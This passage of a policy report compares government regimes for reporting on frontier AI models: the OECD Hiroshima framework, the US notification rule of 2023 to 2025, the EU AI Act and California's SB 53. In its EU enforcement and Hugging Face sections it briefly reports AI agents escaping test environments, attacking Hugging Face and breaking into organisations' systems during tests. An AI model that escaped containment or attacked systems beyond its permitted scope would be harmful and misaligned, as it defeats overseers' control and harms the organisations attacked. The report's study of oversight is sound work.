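| Pledged, but new to the framework | 40 | 10 (25%) |

The count of 16 is based on the assumption that an unnamed American entry from 2026 is from Google, whose 2025 entry also lacks a name. The pledge list also has a blank space, and if that was Google's, 21 of 56 organisations have kept their pledge.

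OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that returned. The nine that did not return were ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, an American research and education service. Five of them (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) had pledged in May to report again.

By 30 November all nine had missed the OECD's deadline to renew within 12 months of publishing their reports, although ABEJA's deadline had passed only 12 days earlier. Fourteen of the 16 organisations that did return were also late. They had first reported in the spring of 2025 or before, and did not report again until June 2026 or later. Only Hitachi and Infosys, which had joined late in 2025, renewed within a year.

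Of the 25 first-round reporters, 23 missed the yearly deadline, yet all 25 original reports were still on the register. The penalty, however, is removal from the OECD's page for the HAIP Brand, the label it gives to participants, and the OECD could impose it while keeping old reports available. The OECD also had a good reason to be lenient in the spring of 2026, when it was about to replace the form, but that reason was much weaker by November, six months after the launch.

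A much smaller share of organisations had kept their pledges than in the first round, when all 13 did. The new group was much larger and consisted mostly of organisations that had never reported, and only a quarter of those newcomers had filed. Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando were among the organisations still missing. Some may just be late, as Amazon was. Its first report appeared in October 2025, more than six months after the first-round deadline, and still counted as a kept pledge. The pledge list was also a poor guide to who would take part, since 15 organisations that it did not name reported in 2026.

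Reporting also slowed after the summer. The register lists 16 of the new reports under the second quarter of 2026, 15 under the third, and four under the first two months of the fourth. None of those four came from an organisation on the pledge list. The register gives 2 October as the publication date of all 31 reports from June to September, which suggests that the OECD held the earliest for about three months.

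At the launch, the OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. In its post of 23 November, it gave the cut-off as 15 January 2027. The extension gives the 35 named organisations that have not kept their pledge another four and a half months to be included. It also postpones the fuller analysis that could show whether the written answers have become more detailed since the first round.

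## The United States' notification rule of 2023 to 2025

Unlike the OECD, which has never asked companies about training runs in progress, the United States government did so for about a year under Executive Order 14110. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models".

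### What section 4.2 required

Biden defined dual-use foundation models largely by what they can do. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked in a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. His examples included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards against such uses.

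A company cannot be sure before training whether a model will fit this description. Section 4.2 therefore required the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting, and it provided temporary ones. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10^23. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which some university laboratories could afford.

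A company above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about any training under way or planned, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model weights and how it protected them. It also had to report its red-teaming results and what it had done to improve them. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, this meant the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests.

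Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. The temporary threshold was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At 40% of that speed, a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. These reports could have helped officials check on developers, because officials would have known who owned clusters capable of a large run even if nobody had reported the run itself.

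Biden also told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines for a large training run. The government would then have heard about the run from the cloud company rather than the developer.

### The Defense Production Act

A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act allows the president to demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security exercises this power.

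The Bureau explained its reasoning in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models, how reliable and secure those models were, and what an adversary could do with them.

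The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasted this Cold War defence law with the order's broad concerns, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses. This objection fits the order as a whole better than section 4.2, whose required reports dealt mainly with theft, weapons and hacking. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security and some protection of critical infrastructure.

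### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In its Federal Register notice that September, the Bureau confirmed that it had collected information this way, but it did not name the companies, say how many had answered or describe what it had learned. Outsiders cannot tell from the notice whether any company had reported a run above 10^26 or failed to answer.

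The Act required some of this secrecy. It prohibits the government from disclosing such business information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. But publishing only the number of respondents would probably have revealed little about any one company, and it would have let the public judge whether the duty was working.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

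The survey was a single exercise, and Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis". On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed a regular procedure:

1. Every 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails the Bureau if it is carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or plans to do either within six months.
2. The Bureau replies with questions about training, model weights, red-teaming results and other matters of safety or national security. The company has 30 calendar days to answer.
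3. If the notification or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them, and another 14 if they are still incomplete.
4. If the Bureau needs an answer clarified, the company has seven days, and may ask for more.
5. A company with nothing further to report confirms this in each of the next seven quarters, after which it can stop.

A company that gave notice in April 2025 and then abandoned large training runs would have had to keep confirming until January 2027 that it had stopped. Without these confirmations, the Bureau could not have told whether a silent company had stopped or was ignoring the rule.

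The six-month forecast is the most valuable part of the design, since according to the Bureau the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But the fixed reporting dates left a gap. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run in May would not have had to report it until 15 July, and with a big enough cluster it could have finished the run by then. This would seldom happen by accident, because large runs take a long time to prepare.

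The threshold's wording left another possible gap. The Bureau counted fine-tuning as training, but it applied the threshold to a "training run" rather than to the model's total compute. A developer that trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each might have argued that neither required a notification. The EU avoids this problem by counting cumulative compute.

The Bureau also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

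The rule would have applied to American organisations, including their foreign branches, and to individuals in the United States. It would not have covered a Chinese company training a model in China, even if Americans later used the model.

The Bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The lower bound of zero is surprising because the Bureau had already surveyed the industry. The Bureau may have been protecting respondents' confidentiality, or it may have found only plans to exceed the thresholds.

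It estimated that the work would take all respondents combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The OECD estimated that a report under the pilot of version 2.0 would take three to four hours. For a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run, even 330 hours of staff time is a minor cost.

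The Bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-teaming and safety practices. He also proposed a register of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for company employees. The rule had no routine procedure for checking a company's answers, although the Act would have allowed inspections. Through the confidential channel, an employee could have told the Bureau about a test result that the company had left out.

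### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The proposed rule was still unfinished. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a November entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as neither enacted nor final. The Bureau does not seem to have formally withdrawn the rule, but the revocation removed the instruction it was meant to carry out.

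The requirement was designed to cover few companies, no more than 15 by the Bureau's estimate. Nobody outside the government can calculate uptake, because the Bureau did not publish how many companies it surveyed or how many answered. The reports could have been highly informative for officials, because they covered plans, security measures and test results that companies seldom publish, and could arrive before training began, but the public learned nothing from them. The order lasted just under 15 months and the reporting under it lasted less than 12, so the Bureau never received the series of quarterly reports that would have shown how companies' plans and safeguards were changing.

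### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the 10^26 threshold in state laws, but no federal duty had replaced Biden's by early December 2026. The nearest federal arrangement is a voluntary one that Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. He also ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence or permit.

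The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations and without considering compute, so a model that is dangerous only for its knowledge of biology might not qualify. A developer can calculate its own training compute, but it cannot run a classified test, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* includes a proposal to keep the tests classified but add a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

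With access to a model, officials can test it themselves rather than rely on the developer's written report. But access comes much later than reports did under Biden's order, which covered training that had not yet begun. Under Trump's framework, the government may first see a model a month before its release to partners.

The administration finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the developers have to disclose the test results or who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company submitted its GPT-6 Astra model. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's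 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Uptake is therefore as hard to measure as it was under Biden's survey.

Some critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, doubt that the framework is really voluntary. In June, after pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. This happened before the framework was ready and involved only one company, but it suggests that developers may find a federal request hard to refuse.

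The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release, under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024, and other leading developers joined in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not require companies to report to the government. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In the one-page accord, the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge.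 The internal team and the auditor report to that committee.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides neither a common testing method nor a government-appointed auditor. Outside auditing could provide some of the verification that both Biden's survey and the Hiroshima framework lacked, but only a company's own directors are sure to see the results.

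### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to make reporting compulsory again. The proposal closest to Biden's requirement is the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, which could be extended by another 30. Unlike Biden's order, the bill ties the requirement to a model's release, so officials might still not hear about a training run until it was over.

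The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million the year before. Unlike a threshold in FLOP, a dollar threshold exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper.

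Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, includes incident reporting and outside audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of its two sponsors was rewriting it to expand the incident reports and add disclosures about AI systems that help to build new models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would have the largest developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain because a Republican holds the White House.

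## The European Union's notification duty for the largest models

The EU's notification duty is part of the AI Act, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can repeal. Biden's reporting requirement rested on an executive order, which a new president could revoke immediately. The EU also requires more than Biden's order did, since a provider above the threshold must test its model and reduce the risks as well as report.

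### Who must notify, and when

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legislators added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A provider whose model matched the most advanced ones with less compute would also have to notify, although it might not realise this until it had tested the model against its competitors' products.

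The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The legislators named two kinds of progress, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets smaller companies train models with 10^25 FLOP. By late July 2026 the Commission had not changed the threshold.

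Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission "without delay" and within two weeks at most (European Commission, *Article 52*, online edition). The provider has to show in the notification that the model meets the condition, which most would do with their compute estimate.

According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, a provider that uses its notification to argue that its model poses no systemic risk must base the argument on the model's capabilities. The provider could submit, for example, test results far below those of the leading models. Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones of its time, it should become easier for providers to obtain an exception for a model of a given size as the leading models improve. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as posing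 systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

The Commission may designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts. The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. Under one of them, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A fairly small model that a compute threshold alone would miss could therefore qualify because so many companies depend on it. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons.

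The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but left all of this unchanged. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not amend Articles 51 to 55. It does amend Article 56, on codes of practice, which set out in detail how providers can meet their duties. The Commission could previously approve such a code through a legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the legislators deleted this power.

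### Counting the compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, toward the threshold. This partly addresses Erben and colleagues' concern that synthetic data make pre-training compute a poorer guide to capability.

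Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which an older model with 400 billion parameters will generate. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on a token.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
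| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | The company's own estimate | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Without the synthetic data, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If the company decides on 1 March 2027 to include the synthetic data, it knows from that day that the model will cross the threshold, and it must notify the Commission by 15 March even if training starts in May. If it adds the synthetic data only in September, the two weeks begin then.

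Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, and responsible for it, if it changes the original significantly. The rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that spent 4 × 10^24 FLOP on adapting it to legal work would have to notify the Commission, while one that spent 10^24 would not. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

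That much computing costs more than two million dollars at the chip price Heim and Koessler used, so the rule excludes nearly all businesses that adapt existing models. It is less suitable for catching dangerous changes, because removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, and whoever does it would normally stay far below the one-third threshold. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, but it would first have to hear about the change from someone else.

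### What a notification leads to

Every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the model's size, must prepare technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

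Article 55 sets four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and work to reduce risks that arise during development as well as use. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and secure both the model and the computers that hold it.

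The EU relies more heavily on a compute threshold than Heim and Koessler, who proposed using one as a first filter. All four duties follow from the presumption, and a provider with a large but unremarkable model has to rebut it to avoid them. The duties can scale with risk, since a provider that finds few risks has few to reduce, but it still has to pay for the evaluation.

Article 55 is short and leaves unclear how much testing is enough. The usual guide is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but unlike the G7's Code of Conduct, the Code of Practice is a way to meet duties that apply whether or not a company signs.

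According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories promise to write a safety and security framework that explains when they will test their models, which levels of risk they consider acceptable and who in the company is responsible. They must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that. If the company in the example notified on 15 March 2027, it would have to confirm its framework by 12 April and hand it over by 19 April, before training had begun.

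The company must also estimate in the framework when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far, and justify the estimate. This forecast is less exact about dates and computing power than the six-month notices in the proposed American rule, but it concerns dangerous capabilities, which regulators ultimately care about.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the risks it found, the tests it ran, the conclusions of outside evaluators and the safeguards it chose. It may release the model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable by its own criteria, whether or not it has published them. The AI Office therefore sees the reasoning behind a release, but the release does not need its approval. Signatories also promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports where this is necessary to reduce risks.

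For serious incidents, the Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Those periods start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, so their usefulness depends on how well it monitors for incidents.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

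OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the start of enforcement. Amazon also signed, and all six companies accepted the whole document, including the safety chapter.

In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and objected to other parts, especially the copyright rules. It therefore has to show another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

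Kaplan's second objection has some basis. Article 55 is only a few lines long and does not mention outside evaluators or forecasts of future risk, which the safety chapter covers in detail. But refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from any of the Act's duties. If one of its models poses systemic risk, the company must still notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and offer "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Not signing gives Meta more freedom, but it has less certainty than signatories, which know in advance roughly what the Commission expects.

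### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers, demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The 15 million euro maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million.

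The Commission also added 38 staff to the AI Office and opened two reporting channels, one for employees who want to report violations confidentially and another for users who suspect violations, according to the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The employee channel resembles the one Chaudhry suggested for the American rule. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also lodge formal complaints.

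The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent providers a "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Despite the title, providers of general-purpose models can receive the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Answering is optional for some requests about AI systems.

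A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If Mondaq is right, most recipients came to the Commission's attention because of copyright and transparency, so the figure of 30 doesn't show how many companies have models above 10^25 FLOP.

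The requests came after AI agents broke out of their test environments over the summer. In the best-known case, about 700 agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them about these incidents before making them public. This counts in favour of the EU's arrangement, although the officials described the contacts as informal and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

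By November the Commission was less satisfied. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, said it had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and what had happened in Europe.

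Virkkunen's reason was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which has little to do with secrecy. A developer can hardly overlook a training run that costs millions, so it already has the information it must give the EU. But it can easily overlook an agent that has escaped from a test, and even the threat of a fine cannot make it report an incident it has not noticed. For incidents, the duty to monitor models therefore matters at least as much as the duty to report.

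Article 55 of the Act requires providers of very capable models to carry out adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify who must do it. The commitment to use outside experts, which she also attributed to the Act, comes from the Code of Practice. This makes little practical difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Code, but Meta, which did not sign, could contest a demand for outside testing.

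Requests for information are a preliminary step, and Virkkunen said in November that formal investigations could follow. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were meanwhile urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. In the first months, the Commission showed that it was willing to request information, but it is not yet clear how it will respond to inadequate answers.

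### The missing list

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires, or the number of notifications it has received. The article sets no date for the first list, so the Commission has not necessarily missed a deadline. Some delay is also understandable. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an early list might leave out well-known models. Providers also notify the Commission before training ends, so naming a model could reveal a product that its developer has not announced.

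Neither reason explains why no total has been published. A total would be as harmless to publish as the number of companies that answered the American survey, and outsiders could compare it with independent estimates of how many models exceed the threshold. A large gap would suggest that some providers had failed to notify or that the estimates were wrong.

The lack of a public list also weakens the Commission's complaint channels, because for now only the Commission and the providers know which models it is supervising. A company that builds on a large model may suspect that the provider has neglected its safety duties, but it cannot look up whether those duties apply. An employee may know that a model crossed 10^25 FLOP but not whether the legal department notified the Commission.

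## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets reporting requirements for the largest developers. As in the EU, a compute threshold determines who must report, but companies publish most of the material and send only part of it to officials in confidence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill after objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 left out that bill's section on outside audits. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, while several trade associations opposed it or wanted changes.

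In SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), California's legislators explained why they did not want to rely on voluntary reporting. They said that the major developers already published safety frameworks as standard practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislators cited no survey to support this, though Bogen and colleagues later found similar unevenness in the Hiroshima reports.

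### Who must report in California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started training one and intend to use that many. The count includes fine-tuning, other material changes, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would be over the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^26. The law has no explicit rule on computing used to generate synthetic data, so the same model could have a higher total under the EU's rules.

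A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large developers:

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish, follow and review yearly | The public |
| Transparency report for each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | The public |
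| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State officials |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 15 days | State officials |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | |

The revenue test spares companies that could not afford the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would count as small even if its model were among the most capable in the world. It would still have to publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

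California also has no equivalent of the EU's notification. A company that crosses 10^26 FLOP does not have to tell the state, and its transparency report need not include a compute figure. The state may therefore learn of a large model only when the developer releases it, whereas the EU should be told before training begins. SB 53 does little to help officials find out which models are in training, which was the problem Biden's order addressed.

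Few companies have passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports only a handful of models above it, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's law. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, which would be hard now.

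### What companies must publish

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

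The framework has to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. Many of these topics also appear in the Hiroshima questionnaire, and in both cases the company decides how strict to be. For example, SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach to outside assessment but sets no minimum amount.

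Unlike a Hiroshima participant, the company must follow what it has written or face a penalty. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. This addresses a problem Bogen and colleagues found in the Hiroshima reports, which is that a company can quietly edit a linked page after filing. But the penalty, like the OECD's threat of delisting, may encourage vague writing.

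The transparency report covers a particular model, and the developer must publish it by the day of release. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put this information in a system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model.

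SB 53 requires companies to summarise results, whereas on the first Hiroshima form the OECD asked only whether a company publishes such material. A Hiroshima report covers more subjects, including training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, which SB 53 leaves out. On severe risks, however, California uses a compute threshold to require the same kind of public account that the OECD can only request.

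Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Participants in the Hiroshima framework leave confidential material out of their reports, so readers cannot tell that anything is missing.

### What goes to the state in confidence

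Some of the greatest risks may arise before a model's release, when a developer's own staff and agents are using it. A large developer must therefore send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office. Developers submit both these summaries and incident reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. Both are exempt from requests under the state's public records law.

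Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Until the first summary appears, outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has reported an incident. California has still committed to more openness than the federal government or the European Commission, neither of which has published even a count of the notifications it received.

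SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers or violations, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

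Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous employee reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. If an employee accuses a director, that director does not receive the report.

### How well companies have complied

The best-known dispute over compliance arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation, saying that a statement in the model's safety report clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks.

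The dispute shows one difficulty in holding companies to documents they write themselves. If a framework's wording is ambiguous, the company can choose the reading that fits what it did. A court could decide whether that reading is reasonable, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and he does not appear to have brought a case over the model.

Nobody seems to have reviewed the SB 53 documents as a set, as Bogen and colleagues did with the Hiroshima reports, and one contested accusation is not enough evidence to judge compliance. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group ARI predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It criticised SB 53 for lacking any systematic way to verify compliance, which left the state dependent on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

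Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation. They see it as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The purpose is to gather evidence for later laws, since nobody yet knows which rules would work. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so it comes from people close to both the companies and the government.

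SB 53 develops the first half of that bargain much more than the second. Officials receive reports and can sue over false ones, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections or give them access to the models. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

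In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was an early test of the incident rules, but OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it to California. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

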